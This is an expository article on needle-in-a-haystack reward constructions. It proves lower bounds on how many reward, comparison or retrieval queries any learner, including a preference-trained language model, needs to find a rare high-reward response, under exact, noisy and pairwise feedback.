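# Needle-in-a-haystack reward constructions: proving that a learner needs many queries to find a rare high-reward response

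## Rewards, queries and lower bounds

A needle-in-a-haystack reward construction is a family of learning problems that differ only in which response earns a high reward. Theorists use these families to prove that no learner can reliably find a rare good response without a great deal of feedback, and recent work extends the idea to language models that learn from human or automated judgements. For example, a proof checker can verify a correct proof that no model has yet written. The constructions are relevant to how many failed attempts the checker might have to check before training could produce that proof.

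A question has 1,000 sealed answers, numbered 1 to 1,000. A judge gives one of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. A learner can submit answers one at a time, and it receives the reward after each submission. Each answer is a *response*, a complete output that the learner can submit for judgement (called an "arm" or "action" in the bandit literature, introduced below). The response with the high reward is the *target*. Each submission is a *reward query*. There are N responses, and the learner makes q queries. After its queries, the learner returns a *policy*, a rule that gives each response a probability for each prompt (the question or instruction that calls for a response). A language model is a policy. A learner that has found the target can return a policy that always chooses it and earns 1, while a policy that picks among the 1,000 answers at random earns 0.001 on average.

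Any of the 1,000 answers could be the target, so the game is a set of 1,000 problems, one for each possible target. Together they form a *hard-instance family*, a set of problems built so that a learner that does well on some of them must do badly on others unless it makes many queries. Much of the difficulty comes from the seals. An answer's wording, number and neighbours give no hint about the target, so a reward of 0 rules out only the answer that received it.

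### How a model learns from a judge

Preference learning starts with a *base policy*, a model that has already had its general training. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up. The base policy generates two responses to a prompt, and an annotator, either a person or another language model, picks the better one. Training on a dataset of these pairs then shifts the policy towards the preferred responses. Developers can do this in two stages, first fitting a *reward model* that predicts the annotator's reward for new responses and then adjusting the policy to score well on it. Or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. In the offline version, all the pairs are collected before training starts. In the online version, the current policy generates new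 pairs in every round, so the annotator also compares responses from the updated model.

Some judges give scores instead of comparisons. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a verifier that gives a reward of 1 when the model's output equals the single correct response and 0 otherwise. This is the sealed-answers judge with a string of tokens (the word-pieces that a language model generates) in place of a number. For comparisons, researchers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that one response beats another is the logistic function of the first response's reward minus the second's. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time.

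Training rarely chases reward alone. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, write the goal as the maximisation of

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the new policy, π_ref the base policy, x a prompt and y a response that π generates. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving probability away from the base policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the response divided by π_ref's. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on things that the base policy seldom produces. The weight β sets the price. Foster and his co-authors count a learner as successful if, with high probability, its final policy comes within a small ε of the best attainable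 J_β.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the sealed-answers example, suppose the base policy gives every answer probability 1/1,000. At β = 0.1, the target's weight grows by a factor of about 22,000, and the best policy outputs the target 96% of the time. At β = 0.2, the factor is only 148 and the share falls to 13%. At β = 0.5, the share is below 1%, and a learner that makes no queries and returns the base policy misses the optimum by only about 0.002. When the penalty is heavy enough, searching for the target gains almost nothing, because even the best policy rarely outputs it. Hardness results for preference learning therefore concern small β, which lets the learned policy move far from the base policy. Xie and colleagues also focus on small β, because it allows a model to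 produce something new, though they describe the choice of β as important for safety and reliability.

### What a lower bound claims

A *lower bound* is a proof that every learner in a stated class needs at least a given number of queries. Unlike a report that some familiar algorithm performed badly, it also covers learners that nobody has invented yet. For the sealed answers, the claim is that every learner that makes at most q reward queries fails on at least one instance in the family, and that instance may depend on the learner.

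Suppose that q is 100. One learner submits answers 1 to 100 in order and fails if the target is 950. Another starts at 1,000 and works downwards, so it reaches 950 on its 51st query but fails if the target is 12. Whether a target is hard to find depends on the learner.

With the order of the quantifiers reversed, the claim would be that some instance defeats every learner, which is false. If the target is 417, a learner that ignores the judge and always outputs 417 solves the instance with no queries. Nobody would have a reason to choose that learner, but a statement about every learner has to cover it. The same argument works for any other fixed target, so no single instance is hard for every learner, and a proof needs a family of instances large enough that no constant answer suits them all. Such a proof measures the learner's ignorance of which instance it faces.

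Two problem instances can be enough to prove a lower bound. The technique comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random payoff each time. The learner's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020), which deals with bandits whose arms also use up limited resources, builds pairs of instances whose average payoffs and resource use differ by at most a small ε. The feedback looks almost the same in both, so a learner cannot quickly tell which one it is in, and any algorithm has high regret on at least one of them.

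Bandit theorists prove claims of several strengths, which *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) sets out. The weakest is the one above, that any algorithm does badly on some instance of the family. A proof may instead draw the instance at random from a fixed distribution and show that any algorithm does badly on average. This is at least as strong, because the worst instance can be no better than the average one. The strongest claim is that an algorithm does badly on every instance. A theorem of this kind has to exclude the learner that always outputs 417, because that learner does well on one instance. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the classic bound of this kind in 1985 by restricting the algorithm, in effect requiring that its regret not be too high. A learner that always outputs 417 cannot meet this requirement across the family, since it loses on the other 999 instances.

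Most needle constructions draw the target uniformly at random from the N responses. This lets the proof use one calculation that covers all learners instead of finding a hard instance for each, and a short counting argument then shows that many queries are unavoidable. The proof does not assume that good answers to real prompts are scattered at random, and the theorem does not establish how often real problems resemble the constructed family. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns that worst-case guarantees can be far too pessimistic when the bad instances almost never occur, and this warning applies here too. Averaging over an assumed distribution can also mislead, because that distribution may be badly idealised.

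The proof of a lower bound for "some instance" often shows that every learner does badly on many instances. One result in *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) concerns a family of k groups of payoff functions. If the learner plays t rounds, with t at most k/(128ε²), then any algorithm has regret of at least εt/60 on every function in at least half of the groups.

### Reward queries, sampling queries and computing time

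The sealed-answers game counts only the judge's verdicts. Training a language model uses other resources too, and a theorem about one resource may not apply to the others.

Reward queries are often the scarce resource. Foster and colleagues point out that human labels cost money and that running code or checking a formal proof can be slow. A lower bound on reward queries also holds however powerful the learner's computer is, because computation alone cannot reveal a reward the learner has not queried.

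A *sampling query* is a request to a model to generate a response or a token, with no feedback on its quality. The sealed-answers game needs no sampling queries because the learner can name any answer, such as 417, and submit it. There are far too many possible long texts to list, so Foster and colleagues let the learner obtain responses only by sampling from a model. The learner may then fail to find a target that the model almost never generates, even if it can consult the judge without limit. They prove their lower bound on sampling queries using a single hidden response of this kind. The bound grows with the coverage coefficient, which measures how far the base policy underweights the responses that the best policy makes likely.

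In the simplest online version of DPO, the number of responses generated equals the number judged, because the policy generates two responses per round and the judge sees both. Other learners generate many responses but submit only a few to the judge. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes the learner's interactions with its environment from its queries to human evaluators, and gives a procedure that reduces the queries. The procedure keeps track of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When these functions roughly agree about a new response, it uses them to assign the reward, and it queries the evaluators only when they disagree. The number of queries then depends on how complicated the reward function is to learn, rather than on how many responses the training algorithm processes.

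The number of sampling queries depends on how the learner may query the model. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) compares two kinds of access while holding the reward, the KL penalty and the set of available policies fixed. In the first, every query starts a new response from the first token. In the second, the learner may return to a *prefix*, the tokens of a response produced so far, and query the model from there. On the problems Rege constructs, this difference alone changes the number of queries exponentially.

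Computing time is the total work, including whatever the learner does between queries. Each sampling query takes at least one step, so a lower bound on sampling queries is also a lower bound on time, and Foster and colleagues use the number of sampling queries as a stand-in for running time. But making few queries does not guarantee a short running time. XPO, proposed by Xie and colleagues, adds to DPO a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. It needs only a moderate number of reward queries and generates two responses per round. However, Foster and colleagues note that the bonus makes the optimisation problem in each round non-convex, and that nobody knows whether it can be solved in polynomial time, even for a very simple class of policies.

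### Earlier uses of the needle

The needle-in-a-haystack image is older than its use for language models. Amin, Kearns and Syed (2010), in *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension*, apply it to bandits with a very large or infinite number of arms, such as a search engine's choice among web pages. They also treat a noise-free version, known as black-box optimisation, in which an algorithm chooses inputs to an unknown function, observes the exact value at each, and tries to find an input that maximises the function. Their first example is a set of functions that each equal 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. They call this the "canonical" needle in a haystack, which suggests that the phrase was already familiar.

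Amin and colleagues define the haystack dimension, which measures how needle-like a family of functions is. A query helps if it hits the maximum or if the observed value rules out some of the functions. For any subset of the family, there is a largest fraction of functions that a single query is guaranteed to either maximize or rule out. The haystack dimension is the inverse of this fraction for the subset where it is smallest. In the needle family, each query is guaranteed to maximize or rule out only one function, so the dimension equals the number of candidates, the highest value possible. If all the functions have their maximum at the same point, one query is enough and the dimension is 1. Amin and colleagues prove that any bandit algorithm must keep losing reward at a constant rate for a number of rounds on the order of this dimension. They also prove that a simple greedy algorithm can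 find the maximum of a noise-free function using at most the dimension times the logarithm of the number of functions in queries. Both results concern the number of queries, and the paper explicitly makes no claims about computing time.

Another of their examples adds ten informative inputs to a haystack of 1,024 candidates. The function equals 0 or 1 at each of these inputs, and the ten values give the target's position in binary. The target is still one among 1,024 candidates, but a learner can find it on the eleventh query by querying the ten extra inputs first.

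## One rewarded response among N: the counting proof

The ten extra inputs in that last example help because their values depend on the target's position. Without them, a learner can find the target only by submitting it. What remains is the sealed-answers game, with one problem for each response a and the reward function

r_a(y) = 1 if y = a, and 0 otherwise.

*Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) analyses this family. Researchers on evolutionary algorithms, which search by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions, call it the "needle in the haystack". The learner makes q queries, each of which returns the exact reward. It then names one response and succeeds if that response is the target.

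If the target is equally likely to be any of the N responses, a learner that tests q of them succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/N. The extra 1 accounts for a response that the learner names without testing.

### Counting the responses a learner can reach

We first consider a deterministic learner, which makes no random choices. Its first query is the same on every instance, and each later query can depend only on the rewards received so far. Droste and colleagues represent such a learner as a decision tree, in which each node is a query and each branch leaving it is a possible reward. Here a reward of 1 ends the search, so only the branch for 0 leads to another query. The tree is therefore a single line of queries y₁, y₂, …, y_q, followed by the answer y_{q+1} that the learner names if all q rewards are 0.

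The learner's program determines this list before the first query. If the target is one of the first q responses on the list, the learner receives a reward of 1 and names the target. If the target is y_{q+1}, the learner's untested final answer is correct. If the target is not on the list, every reward is 0 and the final answer is wrong. The list holds at most q + 1 different responses, and each is the target with probability 1/N, so the learner succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/N. For example, with four responses and two queries, a learner might test responses 3 and 1, then name response 4 if both rewards are 0. It fails only if the target is response 2, so it succeeds with probability 3/4.

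The same figure comes from following what the learner knows. At the start each response has probability 1/N of being the target. A reward of 0 rules out one response and leaves the rest equally likely, so after q different misses the target is uniform over the N − q responses that remain. The probability that all q queries miss is

(N−1)/N × (N−2)/(N−1) × … × (N−q)/(N−q+1) = (N−q)/N,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The learner therefore finds the target by testing with probability q/N. Otherwise it guesses among N − q equally likely responses, which adds (N−q)/N × 1/(N−q) = 1/N.

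A learner adapts when it uses earlier rewards to choose later queries. Adapting doesn't help here, because every reward before the first hit is 0 and the learner could have planned for those zeros. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, notes that adaptive and non-adaptive learners need very different numbers of queries for most problems, but the same number for the needle family. On this family, online learning therefore has no advantage over offline learning with the same number of distinct responses.

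Amin and colleagues use a similar observation to prove their lower bound for any finite family. They consider the case where each query returns the least helpful value, which is always 0 in the needle family. A deterministic learner then makes the same queries for every function that these values have not yet ruled out.

### Random choices and the worst case

Training a language model involves random choices, mainly when the model samples its responses. The proof treats all of a learner's random choices as a single seed drawn before the first query. For any fixed seed, the learner is deterministic, so its success probability is at most (q + 1)/N. The randomised learner's success probability is the average over seeds, so it is also at most (q + 1)/N. The bound also covers noisy scores, because a learner that receives exact rewards could use part of its seed to add the noise itself.

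So far the target has been random. To remove that assumption, let p_a be the learner's success probability when the target is a, averaged only over the learner's seeds. The argument above shows that the average of the N numbers p_a is at most (q + 1)/N. The smallest p_a cannot exceed the average, so for every learner there is some target it finds with probability at most (q + 1)/N. This target depends on the learner's program but not on its seed, so an opponent who had read the program could pick it without predicting the learner's random choices.

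This step is an instance of Yao's principle (Yao, 1977, *Probabilistic computations*), which Droste and colleagues state in terms of the expected number of queries. For any probability distribution over the instances, the best deterministic learner needs some average number of queries, and every randomised learner needs at least that many in expectation on its worst instance. Whoever writes the proof can choose the distribution, and a poor choice gives a weak bound. For instance, a distribution that always makes 417 the target gives a bound of one query.

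*The Yao Principle (from Minimax)* gives a version for learners that must succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, and for the hardest distribution the two sides are equal. In the needle family, a learner can achieve this equality by shuffling the N responses, testing the first q, and naming the next one if they all fail. It finds any target with probability exactly (q + 1)/N, so no proof can give a stronger bound, and no distribution over targets is harder than the uniform one.

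Randomness helps a learner in the worst case. A deterministic learner with q < N − 1 queries never succeeds on a target missing from its list, while the shuffling learner has the same chance of success on every target. The two are equally likely to succeed when the target is uniformly random.

### From a named response to a policy

In preference learning, the learner returns a policy, whose expected reward here equals the probability it gives to the target. If a learner makes q queries and we sample one response from the policy it returns, the whole procedure is a learner that names a response, with the seed also covering the randomness in the sampling. The policy's expected reward, averaged over targets and seeds, is therefore at most (q + 1)/N.

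After q misses, a policy that always outputs the same untested response earns 1/(N−q) on average. Dividing probability evenly among all the untested responses earns the same amount, so hedging does not raise the average reward. To come within ε of the best policy's reward on average, a learner needs at least (1−ε)N − 1 queries. For the 1,000 sealed answers and ε = 0.1, this is 899 queries.

The average allows at most a few very good policies among many bad ones. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, so the returned policy gives the target a probability of one half or more in at most a fraction 2(q + 1)/N of cases. These figures apply to reward alone, without a KL penalty.

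### Twenty binary choices

Suppose that each response consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible responses, and that the judge rewards only one of them. After 10,000 queries, the learner's chance of success is at most 10,001/1,048,576, or about 0.95%. To succeed two-thirds of the time, it needs at least 699,050 queries.

Sampling from a model can produce the same response twice, so the table compares a learner that never repeats a test with one that draws every response uniformly at random, with replacement. Both figures include a final untested answer, which for the second learner is one more random draw.

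| Reward queries | Success without repeats | Success with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 524,288 | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| 699,050 | 66.7% | 48.7% |
| 1,048,575 | 100% | 63.2% |

Repeats barely matter while the learner has tested only a small share of the responses, because a new draw rarely matches an earlier one. They matter later, so the second learner needs about 1.15 million draws to reach two-thirds.

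Droste and colleagues instead use the expected number of queries up to and including the one that hits the target. If a learner tests the responses in a fixed order without repeats, a uniformly random target is equally likely to be in any position, so the average is (N + 1)/2. They prove that no learner can do better in the worst case. Random draws with repeats each hit the target with probability 1/N, so they take N queries on average, about twice as many. With 20 binary choices, N is 1,048,576, and the averages are 524,288.5 queries without repeats and 1,048,576 with them.

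Each further binary choice doubles both numbers. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that the bound applies directly to familiar classes of methods such as hill climbing, evolutionary algorithms and ant colony optimisation. These methods all choose responses and observe their values, so their expected time to solve the needle problem grows at least exponentially in the number of binary choices.

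The search takes far more than 20 queries, even though 20 bits are enough to specify the target and each query has two possible results. Droste and colleagues give a general bound based on this count. If every response could be the unique best one and each query has at most k possible results, the learner needs at least ⌈log_k N⌉ − 1 queries. For the 20 choices this gives only 19. The bound is weak here because it allows a full bit per query, which would require the two results to be equally likely. In the needle family the learner can predict a reward of 0 almost with certainty, so seeing it conveys very little. Wei's preprint *Intrinsic Information Flow in Structureless NP Search* (2026) calculates the information in such tests. By its formula, the first query yields about 0.00002 bits on average, and 10,000 queries yield about 0.2 of the 20 bits. This helps explain why the search takes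 so long, but the counting proof gives a stronger bound. It shows that a learner needs N − 1 queries to identify the target with certainty, while Wei's information bound requires only about 63% of N.

### What the uniform prior does

A *prior* is the probability that each response has of being the target before any queries. The proof uses the uniform prior only to assign probability 1/N to each response on the learner's list. Under a different prior, the list is still fixed until the first hit, because all earlier rewards are 0. The learner's probability of success is then the sum of the prior probabilities of the q + 1 responses on its list. This sum is largest for the q + 1 most probable responses, so a learner that knows the prior should test responses in descending order of probability, and no use of the feedback can improve on this.

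The difference can be very large. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,048,576 responses share half the probability equally, and the rest share the other half. A learner that tests 999 of the favoured responses and then names the last one succeeds half the time. With a uniform prior, the same number of queries gives a success rate of about 0.1%. The judge's feedback is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from what the learner knew beforehand. A base policy can supply this knowledge by making some responses more likely than others.

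A uniformly distributed target is the hardest case for the learner, whatever the number of queries. The q + 1 largest of N probabilities that sum to one must total at least (q + 1)/N, with equality when all N are equal. As Doerr observes, a learner that knows a small set containing the target can test its members in random order. For a set of 1,000 responses, this takes 500.5 queries on average, however many other responses exist.

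A learner that relies on a prior also risks the prior being wrong. If the prior ranks the true target last, a search in order of probability tries every other candidate first. The learner can reduce this risk by alternating between the ranked list and a random shuffle, which takes at most about twice as many queries as either search alone.

### Several targets

The count also changes when the judge rewards more than one response. Let m of the N responses be targets, chosen at random. Each response on the learner's list is a target with probability m/N, so the chance of finding at least one is at most (q + 1)m/N. Finding a target takes N/m queries on average if the learner draws at random with repeats, and (N + 1)/(m + 1) if it never repeats a response. The second number is about half the first when there is one target, but almost the same when there are many.

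With 1,024 targets among the 1,048,576 combinations, these averages are 1,024 and about 1,023. The search now takes about a thousand queries instead of half a million, although the judge still gives no partial credit and no single response has become easier to guess. The difficulty depends on the share of responses that earn the reward, not on N alone. This matters for text, where many differently worded responses may express the same correct answer.

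Targets that follow a pattern can take somewhat fewer queries to find. Droste and colleagues study rewards that depend on only d of the binary choices, each of which must have the right value. If ten of the 20 choices matter, the other ten can take any values, so there are again 1,024 targets. A learner that knows which ten matter can test each of their 1,024 settings without repeats, which takes 512.5 queries on average. No learner can do better, because this is a needle problem with N = 1,024. A learner that does not know which ten matter can draw combinations at random, which takes 1,024 queries on average. The best possible average for such a learner lies between these two figures.

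### Partial credit and hints

Partial credit is a bigger problem for the proof. The learner's list of queries was fixed because every miss returned the same reward. If different targets give different rewards for the same wrong response, the decision tree has many branches and the learner can use each reward to choose its next query.

If the judge reports how many of the 20 choices are correct, the learner can submit the target by its 21st query. It first submits "no" for every choice, then switches one choice at a time to "yes". The score rises by one if the switch was right and falls by one if it was wrong. After 19 switches, the first score determines the remaining choice. Droste and colleagues prove this limit of n + 1 queries for n choices. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) reports that the best possible learner needs even fewer, with the number growing only in proportion to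 n/log n.

The number of queries a learner needs depends on how the response is scored. In another family that Droste and colleagues study, the score is the number of correct choices before the first mistake. A learner can start with a random response and correct the first mistake after each query. On average, 10 of the 20 choices start out wrong, so the learner needs an average of 11 queries, including the first. If the score is instead the sum of the correct choices' weights, and the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the learner can work out from one score which choices are right and submit the target on its second query.

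However, a graded score helps the learner find the target only if the rewards for wrong responses depend on which response is the target. Droste and colleagues describe a "trap" in which the target earns 40 and every other response earns its number of "yes" choices. A wrong response earns the same reward whichever other response is the target, so the learner could have calculated that reward without asking. Finding the target therefore takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average, just as in the needle family. A method that follows rising scores will head for the response with 20 "yes" choices, which is usually wrong.

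Hints work in the same way, even when they come from queries that could never be the best response. In one example from Droste and colleagues, the learner searches a network for its largest clique, meaning the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. The judge scores a group by its size if it is a clique and gives 0 otherwise. A network of 100 points has 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, but the learner can discover all the links by submitting each of the 4,950 pairs. It can then work out the largest clique and submit it. The problem is NP-hard, so the calculation before the final query may take a very long time, but it uses no further feedback.

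Conversely, an easy problem can become a needle problem if the judge returns too little information. Standard algorithms quickly find the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others when they can see the distances. Droste and colleagues hide the distances and let the learner submit only complete sets of routes, for which the judge returns the total length. If the links in one set have length 1 and all other links have infinite length, every other set scores infinity, so the learner has to search through the sets one by one. When the judge instead reports a separate length for each destination, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of points. The network is the same in both versions, so the query bound depends on the feedback as much as on the task.

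### A hidden bridge between two stars

*Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting proof to language models that look up facts while answering a question. Facts are links between points in a graph, and answering a question means finding a path between two points, s and t. The model already knows some of the links from training. A retrieval query names a point and returns a random link from that point.

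In the paper's hardest example, the n points form two equal stars, each with a centre and outer points linked only to that centre. One more link, the bridge, joins a random outer point of one star to a random outer point of the other. The model has every link except the bridge, so with a million points it has 999,998 of the 999,999 links. Any path it must find has at most five links.

Blum and colleagues prove their bound for a stronger form of retrieval, which returns only links the model does not yet have. A query about an outer point then returns the bridge if the bridge ends there, and nothing otherwise. This is the needle family with the n/2 − 1 outer points of one star as the candidates. The model finds the bridge within q queries with probability at most q/(n/2 − 1). Splitting the queries between the two stars gives a lower chance, because some queries are wasted when both ends of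 the bridge are found. Blum and colleagues use Yao's principle to extend the result to randomised methods.

If s and t are random points, they lie in the same star about half the time, and the model then needs no queries. Otherwise it must find the bridge, and the known links do not help because the bridge is equally likely to end at any outer point. To succeed on two-thirds of all pairs, the model must find the bridge in at least a third of these remaining cases, which takes about 167,000 queries for a million points.

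The result changes when the missing links are plentiful. Blum and colleagues consider graphs in which the known links form a large connected region and at least a fixed fraction γ of every point's links lead into it. Each query about s or t then has at least a γ chance of reaching the region, so the expected number of queries is on the order of 1/γ and does not grow with the size of the graph. This matches the earlier case of several targets, with γ in place of m/N. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that an unweighted graph greatly simplifies what a language model knows. Their two examples differ in how many useful links remain to be found, and in the one that needs many queries, the model is missing only one fact.

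## Noisy scores and pairwise preferences

When scores are exact, a learner knows it has found the target as soon as it tests it. But human graders' scores are noisy, and annotators in preference learning often choose between two responses instead of scoring them. Noise makes the search much longer. Using comparisons affects the search less than one might expect, but it creates a separate problem when some responses are far better than others.

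### Noisy scores

Suppose every response earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, except for the target, which earns 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ. In the sealed-answers example with Δ = 0.1, the target earns 1 on 60% of queries on average, and each of the other 999 answers does so on 50%. A learner can now query the target, receive a 0 and move on without recognizing it.

Checking even a single response takes many queries. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, shows that a test that distinguishes two distributions with an error rate of at most δ in each direction needs at least ln(1/(8δ))/KL observations, where KL is the divergence between the distributions. The divergence between a reward that is 1 with probability 1/2 and one that is 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ is −½ ln(1 − 4Δ²), or about 2Δ² when Δ is small. At Δ = 0.1 it equals 0.0204, so error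 rates of 1% require at least 124 queries. The obvious test, which counts the successes, takes about 530. Halving Δ roughly quadruples both numbers.

With N responses to search, the learner needs on the order of N/Δ² queries. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) gave the original proof in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. They compare each instance with one that has no target, where every response earns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner's q queries average q/N per response, however it divides them.

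Let n_i be the expected number of queries that response i receives in the world without a target. If i becomes the target, only the rewards from queries about i change their distribution. The divergence between the two worlds' complete records of rewards is therefore n_i times the divergence of a single query, or −½ n_i ln(1 − 4Δ²). Pinsker's inequality then limits how differently the learner can behave: the probability of any event differs between two worlds by at most the square root of half their divergence. Applied to the event that the learner names i, it gives

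P(names i, if i is the target) ≤ P(names i, if there is no target) + ½ √(−n_i ln(1 − 4Δ²)).

The last step averages over all N possible targets. The learner names one response, so the first term on the right averages 1/N. The average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average n_i is q/N. Hence

average success ≤ 1/N + ½ √((q/N) × (−ln(1 − 4Δ²))).

For N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, a learner that succeeds two-thirds of the time needs at least about 43,400 queries. With exact scores, 666 are enough.

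The proof covers adaptive learners because it counts queries only in the world without a target, where no response is worth extra queries. When a target exists, a sensible learner queries it repeatedly once it looks promising, so the target may receive far more than q/N queries, but the proof never has to estimate that number.

Auer and colleagues study regret rather than how to name the target. They apply the same inequality to the number of times the learner plays the target, and set Δ to a quarter of √(N/T), where T is the number of rounds and is at least N. This gap is small enough to go undetected for most of the rounds but large enough that missing the target adds substantial regret, so the regret is of order √(NT). A common textbook variant uses only two worlds. In the first, response 1 is slightly better than the rest. The proof then finds the response that the learner queries least,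 makes it better than response 1 in the second world, and shows that the learner does badly in one of the two. This is the two-instance argument described earlier, except that the second instance depends on the learner.

### What adaptive queries gain

The bound has the right order when the learner has enough queries to succeed often, but it is too loose when queries are few. *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making* (Gu, Han and Qian, 2025) studies nearly the same family, in which the target earns 1 with probability (1 + Δ)/2 and every other response with probability (1 − Δ)/2, so the gap is again Δ. The paper proves that with q queries, for q up to N/Δ², the best possible success probability is of order (1 + qΔ²)/N. This grows linearly with q, as with exact scores, whereas the comparison with a targetless world allows growth in proportion to the square root of q. With N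 = 1,000, Δ = 0.1 and 10,000 queries, that comparison allows a success rate of 32%. Gu and colleagues also show that choosing a different reference world cannot repair the argument.

Their learner shuffles the responses and queries the first one repeatedly, adding 1 to a tally for each reward of 1 and subtracting 1 for each 0. If the tally falls to −1/Δ, it drops the response and starts on the next. When the queries run out, it returns the response it is currently testing. The learner drops a non-target response after 1/Δ² queries on average. The target's tally tends to rise, and with probability at least 86% it never falls to −1/Δ.

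At Δ = 0.1, the threshold is −10 and the learner needs about 100 queries to drop each unrewarded response. With 1,000 responses and 10,000 queries, it reaches the target about a tenth of the time and succeeds roughly 9% of the time. Succeeding two-thirds of the time takes about 77,000 queries, less than twice the lower bound of about 44,200 for this version of the family.

Choosing each query based on earlier rewards helps here, unlike in the exact-score game, where every miss returned 0. A learner that fixes all its queries in advance has to query each response equally often, and some of the 999 unrewarded ones will score well by luck. It needs on the order of (N log N)/Δ² queries to distinguish the target from the luckiest of them. An adaptive learner avoids the log N factor because it stops querying most unrewarded responses early.

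Gu and colleagues use their own algorithm to prove by contradiction that no learner can beat a success probability of (1 + qΔ²)/N by more than a constant factor. Suppose a learner succeeds with probability p after q queries. They run it m times, shuffling the responses before each run, and use the tally method to choose among the m responses it names, which takes at most another m/Δ² queries. The whole procedure succeeds with a probability of order 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p were much larger than (1 + qΔ²)/N, then for a suitable m the procedure would succeed more often than any learner can with a number of queries of order N/Δ².

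They also find that a learner can have the best possible chance of success without collecting the most information. Information about the target first grows in proportion to the number of queries. After about 1/Δ² queries, it grows with the square of the number of queries, because the learner can stay with a promising response and is more likely to be querying the target. After about (log N)/Δ² queries, growth is linear again. In the middle phase, a learner that stops querying a response once it looks good enough collects less information but has almost the same chance of naming the target. Counting bits alone therefore cannot establish the exact limit in that range, just as Wei's information count fell short of the limit for exact scores.

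### One winner in each comparison

The judge can also compare two responses instead of scoring one. We first assume that the target wins every comparison that includes it. Two unrewarded responses have equal rewards, so the judge picks between them by a coin flip, and a comparison is informative only if it includes the target.

The list argument from the exact-score game also works here if we fix the coin flips in advance along with the learner's random seed. The learner then works through a fixed list of pairs until a comparison includes the target. The q comparisons contain at most 2q different responses, and the learner may name one more that it never compared. Its average success rate is therefore at most (2q + 1)/N, so it needs at least about N/3 comparisons to succeed two-thirds of the time, or 333 for 1,000 responses.

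A knockout tournament finds the target with certainty in N − 1 comparisons, since each comparison eliminates one response and the target never loses. For 1,000 responses that is 999 comparisons, about twice the 500 that the list argument requires for certainty. The gap exists because every compared response counts toward success in the list argument, although many of them may still be in contention at the end.

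A finer count closes the gap. Each response starts with a stake of 1, which doubles whenever the response wins and drops to 0 when it loses. The target always wins its comparisons, and all other comparisons are coin flips, so a response's stake equals the probability of the verdicts if that response is the target, divided by their probability if there is no target. The learner's average probability of success is therefore 1/N times the expected stake of the response it names, with the expectation taken as if every verdict were a coin flip.

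The next step is to add up the amounts by which the surviving stakes exceed 1. Two survivors with stakes v and w contribute v + w − 2 before they are compared. Afterwards only one survives, with a stake of 2v or 2w, and it contributes v + w − 1 on average. Each comparison of two survivors therefore raises the expected total by 1, and a comparison that includes an eliminated response raises it by less. After q comparisons, the named response has an expected stake of at most q + 1, so average success is at most (q + 1)/N.

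This limit is the same as the one for exact scores. A learner reaches it by keeping the latest winner and comparing it with a new response each time. After q comparisons it has seen q + 1 responses, and if the target is among them, the target is the current winner. In the needle family, a reliable comparison is therefore as useful as an exact score, even though the judge never reveals whether either response is good.

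### Noise over twenty rounds

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the target can lose a match, and in a knockout tournament one loss eliminates it. A tournament among the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 binary choices has 20 rounds, and the target has to win all of them. The table gives its chances for several differences in reward between the target and the rest, first with one comparison per match and then with the best of five.

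| Reward gap | Wins one comparison | Wins 20 single comparisons | Wins 20 best-of-five matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 38% | 98% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 8% | 75% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.2% | 7% |

At a gap of 1, each match must be a best of 17 for the target to win the tournament about two-thirds of the time. This takes almost 18 million comparisons, or 17 for each response. A better schedule uses fewer comparisons per match in the early rounds, which contain most of the matches. If first-round matches are best of seven and each later round adds two comparisons per match, the target wins about 70% of the time and the total falls to 9.4 million. Longer tournaments can use the same schedule at about nine comparisons per response, so this kind of noise multiplies the number of comparisons by a constant and leaves it proportional to N.

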